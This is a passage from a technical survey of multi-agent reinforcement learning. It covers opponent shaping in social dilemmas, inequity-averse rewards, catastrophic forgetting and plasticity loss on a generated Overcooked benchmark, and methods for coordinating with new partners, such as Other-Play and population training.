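Most of this work covers two agents. Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies to larger groups, changes only the advantage that PPO uses:

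$$A^{*}_{i,t}=A_{i,t}+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_{i,k}\Big)A_{j,t}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of shaping. If recent play has gone better than expected for agent $i$, the inner sum is positive and the agent favours actions that help the others, while if it has gone worse, the agent favours actions that hurt them. This is a form of reciprocity, but to use it agent $i$ needs estimates of the other agents' advantages.

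### Cooperation from a mixed training pool

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can learn to shape one another without any of this machinery. They trained small recurrent networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner lost 1.

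Each learner played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners saw the whole history of the current episode but were not told what kind of partner they faced.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method for independent learners, and with predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes the agent more likely to choose actions with higher simulated returns. Agents trained with either method reached mutual cooperation over ten random seeds.

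To explain why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to work out its partner's strategy during an episode and switch to a best response. Its parameters did not change during the episode, so this was in-context adaptation, in which behaviour changes only in response to what the network has just observed.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent adapted to its partner much as an independent learner does, only faster. Under PPI, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, more than its partner but less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Under A2C, it earned about 1.25.

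Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within an episode, and the parameter updates reinforced that cooperation. In the mixed pool, these steps happen at the same time. The fixed strategies keep rewarding in-context adaptation, which makes the learners vulnerable to extortion by one another, and their mutual extortion turns into cooperation.

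Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the set-up, support this account. In one, the agents knew from the start whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and which fixed strategy it was. In the other, they never met fixed strategies. Both ended in mutual defection. In the second ablation, Weis and colleagues also had to change the PPI agents' pretraining data. That change can't explain the whole result, because the A2C agents weren't pretrained and defected too.

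There is less evidence that this cooperation would last. In the staged experiment with A2C, pairs of extortioners that no longer met fixed strategies first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Maintaining cooperation may therefore require keeping the mixed pool. This could be tested directly by removing the fixed strategies once the agents cooperate and continuing to train them.

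PPI's design may also slow any decline. In each of its 30 phases, it retrains the network from scratch on all the games collected so far, and by the last phase the newest games make up less than 3% of the data. A2C updates on fresh games, so it has no older data to slow a decline.

Cooperation may also depend on the agents not tracking how many rounds remain. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent that counted rounds could start to defect near the end, and its partners could learn to defect earlier. The study also covers only two players, two actions and fixed payoffs, so it does not show whether the same training would sustain cooperation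 in a game such as CleanUp, where agents must first learn how to cooperate.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, and each chose its action by producing a single token. They played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The partner updated its parameters with PPO after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome, which let it follow the partner's changes.

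The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper's reward changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The shaper quickly stopped swerving and forced its partner to give way. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of independent learners settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted the stag.

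In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploitation went further than extortion. An extortioner's partner does at least as well as under mutual defection, but this partner received 0.10 when it could have secured 1 by always defecting, so it had stopped responding to its incentives. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while so that the partner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By then the partner may have tried defection too rarely to learn that it gave a higher reward, as happened with the Q-learners in the previous section. If so, a partner that explored more would eventually escape the exploitation.

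Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an independent learner a summary of past play, but the summary alone didn't produce shaping. The shaper succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. However, the experiments used one small model choosing between two tokens, which is much simpler than negotiating in words, and they don't show whether larger models would be better at shaping or at resisting it.

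In the game in the last row of the table, the shaper's own payoff was highest under mutual cooperation, and all the runs ended in cooperation. When the shaper instead received the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium moved to one where its partner exploited it by defecting while the shaper cooperated.

### Searching for shaping rules automatically

All these methods use either a learning rule that researchers designed or a large network that mixes learning with playing. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a learning rule. In their method, DUOS, one network changes the policy of another. After each 20-round match, the first network uses the agent's own experience to adjust how likely the agent is to cooperate after each possible outcome. The researchers trained this rule to maximise the agent's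 return over 100 matches with a copy of the agent, an independent learner, or a player that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained specifically to exploit the rule.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and an independent learner each began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the independent learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's sustained cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time, which is good evidence of shaping.

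Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, even when they came from different training runs. But when copies met during training, each received credit for the pair's average return instead of its own, so the result doesn't show that purely self-interested shapers would learn to cooperate with one another.

Two exploitative agents can do badly when they meet. In a tournament between DUOS and earlier methods, DUOS played Chicken against SHAPER and M-FOS, and they mostly crashed because neither side gave way. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against independent learners. DUOS had the best average score over five games, but Lee and colleagues had left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament after failing to reproduce its published results. In the Coin Game, the search found no shaping. The rule it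 discovered was almost the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning, probably because the rule could only rescale the usual update.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to influence a partner's beliefs rather than the partner's parameters. It could improve behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games. In richer games where players hide their roles, the results depended heavily on critic quality and gradient size.

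### Changing the rewards instead

Shaping leaves each agent's reward as it is. Designers can also change the reward so that exploiting others pays less. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a formula from behavioural economics. Among $N$ agents with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, agent $i$ learns from

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

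The first penalty, which works like envy, applies when others earn more than the agent, and the second, which works like guilt, when the agent earns more than others. Agents in a Markov game collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count less.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, guilt lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to $5-5\beta$. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once $\beta$ is above 0.4, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. With $\beta=0.6$ and no envy, an agent does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Guilt therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which exploration and unreliable partners can still undo cooperation.

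Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five in CleanUp and in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many in one area and never return once the area is bare. Agents could also fine one another. Guilt increased cooperation in CleanUp when enough agents had it, but helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy helped little in CleanUp but much more in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting. Guilt and fines both follow soon after the offence, so agents don't have to connect an apple they pick now with a bare area much later.

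The method requires that a designer control the agents' rewards and that each agent be able to observe what the others earn. The rewards must also be on a comparable scale. If one agent counts in cents and another in dollars, the formula will show inequality even when they earn the same amount.

Removing the added reward would restore the original incentive to defect. Agents with frozen policies would keep cooperating, but agents that kept learning would have a reason to stop unless they had also learned to reciprocate or punish. Hughes and colleagues point out that a cooperative agent must learn to defect effectively before it benefits from defecting, which could delay the decline in cooperation. An envious agent's fines would be less reliable, because once its envy is removed, it may have no reason to give up reward to punish others.

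A selfish newcomer that always defects ends cooperation in a pair, because an agent that feels guilt does better to defect against it. In a larger group, a single envious agent succeeded in Harvest, which suggests that punishment can restrain several selfish agents. But those selfish agents learned alongside the one that fined them. A newcomer that had learned to overharvest elsewhere would have to experience the fines and adapt, and the apples might run out before it did.

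## Forgetting and loss of the ability to learn over long task sequences

All the failures described so far can happen while a team plays a single game. A team that learns one task after another faces two more problems. Training on new tasks can destroy skills learned on earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting), and long training can leave the agents' networks less able to learn anything new (plasticity loss). The distinction matters because some remedies for forgetting make learning harder.

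### Overwritten parameters and inactive units

A network usually stores many skills in the same parameters. When agents train in a new kitchen, each update changes those parameters to improve return there, and the ordinary objective does not protect what the agents learned before. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ gives a loss of $\theta^2$ in kitchen A and $(\theta-1)^2$ in kitchen B. Training in A moves $\theta$ to 0. Training in B then moves it to 1, which raises the loss in A from 0 to 1. At $\theta = 0.5$ the loss would be only 0.25 in each kitchen, but training only in B moves $\theta$ past that point because the loss in B keeps falling until $\theta$ reaches 1.

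Agents can completely forget a task after training on one new one. Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents to move into a formation of three and then into a formation of five, and also in the reverse order. Agents that trained on only one formation learned to solve it every time. But after training on both in turn, in either order, agents in the median run solved none of the test episodes for the first formation.

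Plasticity loss concerns what a network can still learn. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparison with a fresh network:

$$C=c_T(\theta_T^{\text{old}})-c_T(\theta_T^{\text{new}})$$

Here $c_T$ is the loss that remains on task $T$ after training. The parameters $\theta_T^{\text{old}}$ belong to a network that trained on a series of tasks before $T$, and $\theta_T^{\text{new}}$ belong to one that trained only on $T$. If $C$ is positive, the earlier training has made the network worse at learning $T$. A network could forget every earlier task and still have $C = 0$, because $C$ depends only on the loss on $T$.

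One symptom of plasticity loss is a growing number of inactive units. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for everything the agent observes, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is then also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. Klein and colleagues list other symptoms, including growing weights and unstable gradients.

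### How one agent's forgetting can stop a team

In some kitchens, walls separate one cook from the onions and the other from the serving counter. If the cook who can reach the onions forgets to pass them across, the team delivers no soup, even though the other cook's policy is intact. If a task needs all $n$ agents and each independently retains its part with probability $q$, the team retains the task with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.9$, that probability is 81% for two agents and 66% for four.

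Agents that share a network don't forget independently, because one update can change the behaviour of all of them. In a team that is still learning, one agent's forgetting can also change what its partner learns. If one cook forgets to pass onions, the cook at the serving counter earns nothing while it waits, so it may learn to stop waiting. Other tasks are less fragile, such as cooking in an open kitchen, where either cook can make the soup alone and the team loses only the benefit of working in parallel.

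### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), mentioned earlier, protects old skills by adding a penalty to the loss. While the agents learn task $k$, they minimise

$$L=L_k+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\sum_i F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{t,i})^2$$

Here $L_k$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\theta^*_{t,i}$ is the value of parameter $i$ at the end of task $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_{t,i}$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions with respect to parameter $i$. It is large when a small change in that parameter would noticeably change what the agent does.

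In the two-kitchen example, let $\lambda F = 2$. After kitchen A, the agents minimise $(\theta-1)^2+\theta^2$ in kitchen B and settle on $\theta = 0.5$. Every task adds another penalty, so after $n$ kitchens that all favoured $\theta = 0$, the best value in the next one is $1/(1+n)$. The parameter moves 9% of the way to its new ideal value after 10 kitchens, but only 1% after 100. As long as each task adds a similar amount of importance, the total grows without limit and the parameter becomes almost impossible to move.

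Online EWC instead keeps a running total in which old importance decays:

$$\bar F_{k,i}=\nu\,\bar F_{k-1,i}+F_{k,i}$$

The decay factor $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1, and a single penalty with these weights keeps the parameters near their most recent values. If no task adds more than $F_{\max}$, the total can't exceed $F_{\max}/(1-\nu)$, which is $10F_{\max}$ at $\nu = 0.9$. In the example, the parameter can then move 13% of the way after 10 kitchens and 9% after 100. But the penalty protects old skills less well, because a task's importance falls to about a tenth of its original value after 22 more tasks.

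### PackNet and replay

PackNet gives each task its own share of the network. After training on a task, it removes the weights that contribute least, freezes the rest, and frees the removed weights for the next task. To perform an old task, the agents use only the weights that were frozen by the time training on that task ended. Later training can't change their behaviour on that task, but the supply of free weights shrinks with every task.

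Replay methods store some experience from earlier tasks and use it during later training. In averaged gradient episodic memory (AGEM), the agents compute one gradient $g$ from the new task and another, $r$, from a sample of old experience. If the two conflict, so that $g\cdot r<0$, they replace $g$ with

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r$$

This removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on the old sample, at least for a small step. The protection depends on how well the sample represents the old tasks, and stored experience also becomes outdated when teammates are learning, as described earlier.

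### Results over 20 and 100 kitchens

Tomilin and colleagues compared these methods in the June 2026 version of MEAL, their benchmark of generated Overcooked kitchens. A program picks a random size for each kitchen, places the pots, ingredients, counters, walls and cooks, and keeps the kitchen only if the cooks can make and deliver a soup. Level 1 kitchens are 6 or 7 cells wide, and one cook can often do everything alone. Level 3 kitchens are 10 or 11 cells wide with more walls, and cooks often have to pass items across counters.

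Two cooks train with independent PPO for 100 million steps in each kitchen and can't return to earlier ones. Each experiment uses five random seeds. The table shows results for sequences of 20 kitchens. As before, a score of 1 is the best that one cook could do alone. Forgetting is the average share of a team's score in a kitchen that is lost after training there, with more weight on early losses. Forward transfer is positive if a team learns new kitchens faster than one that starts from scratch.

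| Method | Final score, Level 1 | Forgetting, Level 1 | Forward transfer, Level 1 | Final score, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.58 | 0.62 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 1.13 |
| AGEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 1.29 |

Without protection against forgetting, teams averaged 0.05, which is what they would get by scoring 1 in the last kitchen and 0 in the other 19. Teams trained with EWC forgot almost nothing, but they had the worst forward transfer. Their low final score came mostly from failing to learn new kitchens.

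This problem grew with the length of the sequence. EWC's score fell from 1.60 over 10 kitchens to 1.00 over 20 and 0.23 over 100. A team would average 0.23 by scoring 1.60 in about 14 kitchens and nothing in the other 86. Online EWC stayed between 1.45 and 1.61 at all three lengths. These results fit the arithmetic of the two penalties. A smaller $\lambda$ would let EWC keep learning for longer, but it would give weaker protection to what EWC learned in the early kitchens. The comparison over 100 kitchens covers only the two versions of EWC, so it doesn't show how long PackNet would take to run out of free weights.

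How the agents update also affects the scores. With HAPPO's sequential updates, EWC's Level 1 score rose from 1.00 to 1.47 and online EWC's from 1.61 to 1.80, but PackNet's fell from 1.75 to 1.63 and AGEM's from 1.17 to 0.68.

### Larger teams forget more in some environments

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the number of cooks while using online EWC. In Level 2 kitchens, which are 8 or 9 cells wide, forgetting was 0.06 with two cooks, 0.10 with three, 0.82 with four and 0.69 with five. They attribute the rise to interference between the cooks. With more cooks, more policies change at once, and the shared reward makes it harder to tell what each cook contributed.

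The exact size of this effect is uncertain. Teams of four ended with an average score of 0.86. If they had lost 82% of their score in every kitchen, they would have scored about 4.8 right after training, which is high for four cooks. More likely, they lost much of their skill soon after leaving a kitchen and later regained some of it, or a few kitchens accounted for most of the final score. The paper also gives three different values for two cooks at this level, between 0.01 and 0.10, but the gap between two and four cooks is far larger than the differences among these values.

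Results from other environments are mixed. In a navigation task, forgetting rose steadily from two agents to four. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, forgetting stayed at about 0.05 from three agents to eight, while the share of landmarks covered fell from 52% to 18%. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the larger teams had less to forget. They also report forgetting of 1.33 to 1.71 for battles modelled on StarCraft. These figures are hard to interpret because their formula can't give a value above 1.

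### Whether the division of labour survives

A team's score can stay steady while the cooks' roles change, so Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much the cooks' action choices differ, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap, and applied the forgetting formula to this measure. With EWC in Level 1 kitchens, forgetting was 0.01 for the score but 0.58 for the difference in action choices. With online EWC, the values were 0.06 and 0.28. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that cooperation can erode while the team keeps delivering soup.

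Their measure supports the narrower conclusion that the cooks came to behave more alike. If two cooks swap jobs, they still differ by the same amount, so the measure does not detect the change. Cooks can also behave differently without cooperating. In Level 1 kitchens, the measure showed no forgetting in unprotected teams, even though their score forgetting was 0.95.

### Inactive units in repeated kitchens

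To look for plasticity loss, Tomilin and colleagues trained unprotected teams on the same ten Level 1 kitchens up to ten times. They counted a unit as inactive if its average output was at most 1% of the average in its layer. The share of inactive units was 41% with one pass through the kitchens and 51% with ten. Over the ten passes, teams collected on average 20% less reward while learning than in the first pass.

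But inactive units tracked the decline poorly. With three passes, the learning measure had fallen by 17%, while the share of inactive units had risen by only two percentage points. The networks also learned well at first, even with about 41% of their units inactive. Some kitchens showed almost no decline in learning. The experiment didn't include a cook working alone for comparison, so it doesn't show whether teammates make plasticity loss worse.

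EWC's collapse over 100 kitchens probably has a different cause, which is that its penalty prevents the network from learning. The network might learn again if the penalty were removed, but reviving inactive units wouldn't help much while the penalty remained.

### Known tasks, separate heads and changing partners

In MEAL, the agents always receive a label identifying the current kitchen. The network uses this label to select that kitchen's own output layer, called a head, while all kitchens share the earlier layers. Without separate heads, scores fell to about a third for all three methods that Tomilin and colleagues tried, including EWC. Removing the label from the network's input made almost no difference, presumably because the choice of head already carries the same information. A team without labels would first have to infer which task it faced.

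In MEAL's sequence of eight frozen partners, the learning cook trains with each partner for 100 million steps. The first three come from a group trained to work well with their own partners but badly with one another's. The next five are a planner with human-like habits, a cook that handles only onions, one that handles only plates, one that acts at random and one that never moves.

Without protection, the learning cook's score with each partner collapsed almost as soon as training with the next partner began. With online EWC, the cook learned to work with each new partner about as well as it did without protection, but it forgot much less. In one layout, its scores with the earliest partners stayed near or above 1 long after it had stopped training with them. Separate heads helped the cook with online EWC but not the unprotected cook, because its shared layers still changed.

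Retention weakened towards the end of the sequence. The partners always came in the same order, so this could be due to the length of the sequence or the kind of partner. The results also cover only familiar partners with known identities, not coordination with unseen ones.

### Recent methods for teams

Some recent methods are meant for teams whose size or structure changes from task to task. They differ mainly in what they keep fixed and in how the team recognises a task.

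Marzi and colleagues divide the network into an encoder, which summarises how the agents are connected, and a part that chooses actions. Their method, FROG, freezes the encoder after the first task, so later training can cause forgetting only in the part that chooses actions. They combine FROG with penalties such as EWC, and assume that the current task is known and that each task has its own head. In a sequence of six tasks with three to seven agents, teams with FROG learned almost every new formation, but by the end they solved only about 69% of test episodes.

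The figure was 38% with an encoder frozen at random weights, so what the encoder learns from the first task matters. Some versions of FROG had trouble learning later formations when the sequence started with the smallest team. As in MEAL, EWC alone sometimes seemed to retain more only because it had learned less.

In *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train simulated four-legged robots to push objects to a goal, alone or in teams of two or three. They store each skill separately, as a small set of parameters added to a frozen shared network. For a new task, a model that processes images and text describes the scene. The system then finds the stored skill with the most similar description, and the robots train a copy of it.

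Over 14 tasks and three seeds, the final success rate was 95.6%, with no average loss on earlier tasks. EWC reached 86.8% and unprotected training 67.5%. The robots don't need a task label, but choosing skills at random lowered their success rate to 73.4%. This was still higher than unprotected training, which suggests that many of the tasks are similar. Six of the 14 tasks involve only one robot.

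*From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a vector for each task and uses a second network to turn this vector into the layers that choose actions. The agents don't need to store a separate output head for every task, but they still need to know which vector to use. Yao and colleagues report that the method prevents forgetting in StarCraft battles and Level-Based Foraging.

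However, their penalty on the shared layers, like EWC's, adds up over all earlier tasks, so it may become too strong in a long sequence. But the method weakens this penalty when a team's first returns on a new task are low. A test over 100 tasks would show whether this weakening is enough. Marzi and colleagues tested on six tasks and Wang and colleagues on 14, both fewer than the 20 at which EWC's decline was already clear in MEAL.

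### Which remedies for plasticity loss hold up

Most remedies for plasticity loss come from research on single agents. Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 50 remedies and found that general techniques often work better than those designed for plasticity loss. One general technique is layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each layer of a network. In MEAL, removing it lowered scores slightly, but that experiment measured final scores rather than the ability to learn.

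Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, compared layer normalisation with periodic resets, in which an agent restarts its networks from random weights but keeps its stored experience. They trained agents on three simulated movement tasks for one million steps, with a reset every 200,000 steps. Resets helped on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest one.

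The advantage of resets grew with noise in the agent's observations, but not with noise in its actions. Adding layer normalisation to resets worsened results at every level of observation noise, though it helped under action noise. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates became unstable, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity.

Teammates' changing behaviour makes the results of an agent's own actions less predictable, which is closer to action noise than to observation noise. The comparison is loose, because the noise in these experiments had a fixed distribution while teammates keep changing. Resets may also do more harm in a team than for an agent acting alone. An agent that has just been reset acts almost at random, which can make cooperation a poor choice for its partners in games like the Stag Hunt. Agents that learn with PPO, like those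 in MEAL, also keep no long-term store of experience from which to relearn quickly after a reset.

Existing remedies may also work for a different reason than intended. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies single PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. These agents draw each action from a normal distribution whose standard deviation $\sigma$ tends to shrink during training. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradients grow at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of the objective at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ would double the first bound and quadruple the second, so a learning rate that used to be safe could become too high.

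They argue that several remedies work partly by affecting $\sigma$. The result doesn't apply directly to Overcooked, where each cook chooses among six discrete actions. Wang and colleagues' robots would be a better test because their actions are continuous.

Direct evidence from teams of agents is scarce, as Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation*. They trained simulated drones to provide emergency communications while the mission's priorities changed. Each drone's network has several specialised parts, and the method briefly adds random noise to them after every change. Returns were 26.3% higher than with the best alternative, collisions fell by about 75%, and some inactive units became active again after the changes.

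The method also resets the drones' action noise after each change. If Grieco and colleagues are right, this reset alone could restore some ability to learn. Training also relies on clear signals that the mission has entered a new phase. It is still unknown whether established cooperation would survive if one agent reset its network while its partners kept learning.

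## Why conventions learned in training fail with new partners

A team can fail when one member is replaced by an equally capable partner that has learned a different convention. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and distinguishes it from behaviour that the rules of the task require of any successful pair. In Overcooked, every pair has to put onions in the pot, but whether the cooks circle the central counter clockwise or anticlockwise is a convention.

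Researchers study two versions of the problem. In zero-shot coordination, designers train their agents separately, agreeing at most on the algorithm, and the agents must cooperate the first time they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, partners can come from any source, but an agent can learn about them while playing. Most work on ad hoc teamwork gives all agents the same reward, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out, so the failures in this section don't come from conflicting interests.

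### How self-play settles on a convention

Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, the expected return of two policies that train together. This objective does not depend on whether a new partner could follow the same plan.

In the lever game described earlier, a lever's expected payoff is its payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner picks it. Suppose agent 2 happens to pick the third of ten identical levers 12% of the time and each of the others slightly less than 10%. Agent 1 then does best by picking the third lever. As agent 1 picks it more often, agent 2 also earns more by picking it, so a chance difference early in training becomes a fixed convention.

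Once agents in a cooperative game have found one good solution, they have no reason to try anything else, so they rarely see the other solutions. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, contrast this with zero-sum games such as chess, where each player keeps looking for ways to exploit the other and so keeps creating new situations.

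### Other-Play and the distinct lever

Hu and colleagues changed the lever game so that two players who choose the same lever each receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine because the reward is higher. But two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have received 0.9 every time.

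Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, makes agents look for choices like the tenth lever. Its objective is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))$$

where $\phi$ relabels states, actions and observations without changing the game, and $\Phi$ is the set of all such relabellings, or symmetries. In the lever game, $\phi$ can shuffle the nine equal levers but can't move the tenth. During training, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling, so agreeing on "the third lever" no longer works.

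If both agents choose the tenth lever with probability $p$, their expected reward under this objective is

$$0.9p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

If each agent chooses the lever that pays 0.9 with probability $p$, their expected payoff under Other-Play is 0.11 at $p=0$ and 0.9 at $p=1$, but it is lowest near $p=0.11$. Agents that started by choosing all ten levers equally often, at $p=0.1$, and learned by small steps would therefore move away from the best policy, $p=1$. Other-Play changes which policy is best, but agents still have to find it. The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which used 30 random seeds, did find it.

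Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and use a limited supply of hints about colour and rank. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play shuffled them. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

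Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score. When agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, cross-play rose to 22.07. Without Other-Play, agents trained on the same extra task scored 17.65. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 when playing with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent came from an earlier project, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

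Other-Play assumes that the partner's designer has used it too, and that both designers know the game's symmetries. If the game has no symmetries, or nobody knows them, the method may amount to ordinary self-play, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*. In Overcooked, the symmetries differ from one kitchen to the next.

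Some arbitrary conventions also survive the shuffling. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used every colour hint, whatever the colour, to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't disrupt that convention, but a new partner would still misunderstand it.

### Training with a population of partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, designers first train several self-play pairs from different random seeds. They save copies from the start, middle and end of training, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes, so the pool $\mathcal{P}$ also contains unskilled partners. They then train a new agent, the cooperator, to maximise its average return with these frozen partners:

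$$\max_{\pi_C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i\sim\mathcal{P}}\,J(\pi_i,\pi_C)$$

Other methods make the pool of partners more varied, for example by rewarding randomness in the pool's average behaviour or by training agents that can't cooperate with one another. All of them rely on future partners resembling an agent in the pool.

In the lever game, training with a pool of self-play agents can't teach a cooperator to choose the lever that would work best with another well-designed stranger. If the pool's agents are spread evenly over the nine levers that pay 1, the cooperator earns 0.11 on average from any of those levers and nothing from the tenth, so it never learns to choose the tenth. Hu and colleagues tried training a population in Hanabi but did not achieve high cross-play scores, and later noted that the approach was bound to fail in the lever game.

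In *PopGen* (2026), every cooperator trained with one or two partners failed completely with at least one unseen partner. For those trained with three or more, the average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. The variety of behaviour in the training pool stopped growing at about four partners, because the first few already covered most of what the environment allowed.

A large pool can also be unbalanced, because self-play finds some conventions more often than others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) grouped partners by convention, then picked a convention at random before picking a partner that followed it. When the pool was deliberately unbalanced, this improved returns with evenly distributed test partners by up to 40%.

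The average reward in a population of agents can rise while some of them still fail to cooperate with each other. Li and colleagues found that when one population-based method trained agents in Overcooked, the mean reward kept growing, but many agents came to do better with older members of the population than with newer ones. To address this, they trained each new agent more often with the members that cooperate worst.

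It is hard to say which population method works best. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared ad hoc teamwork algorithms with controlled amounts of computation in Level-Based Foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi, and no algorithm was consistently best. Most zero-shot tests use only two agents. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to up to five players, where an agent has to work with familiar teammates and strangers at the same time. Its training method balanced these two demands better than self-play did.

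### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

Two agents with compatible conventions can still get a low cross-play score. If one cook moves a little later than the other's training partner did, the other may end up in a situation that never came up in its training and get stuck, even though both are following the same plan.

*OvercookedV2* tested how much unfamiliar situations contribute to this failure by training ten agents in self-play, with episodes that started from situations recorded when agents from different runs played together. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they had no chance to develop shared conventions. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In Counter Circuit, it rose from 59 to 140, compared with 184 in self-play. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain much of the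 failure with new partners in the original Overcooked, though cross-play scores remained 44 below self-play in Counter Circuit and 71 below in Coordination Ring.

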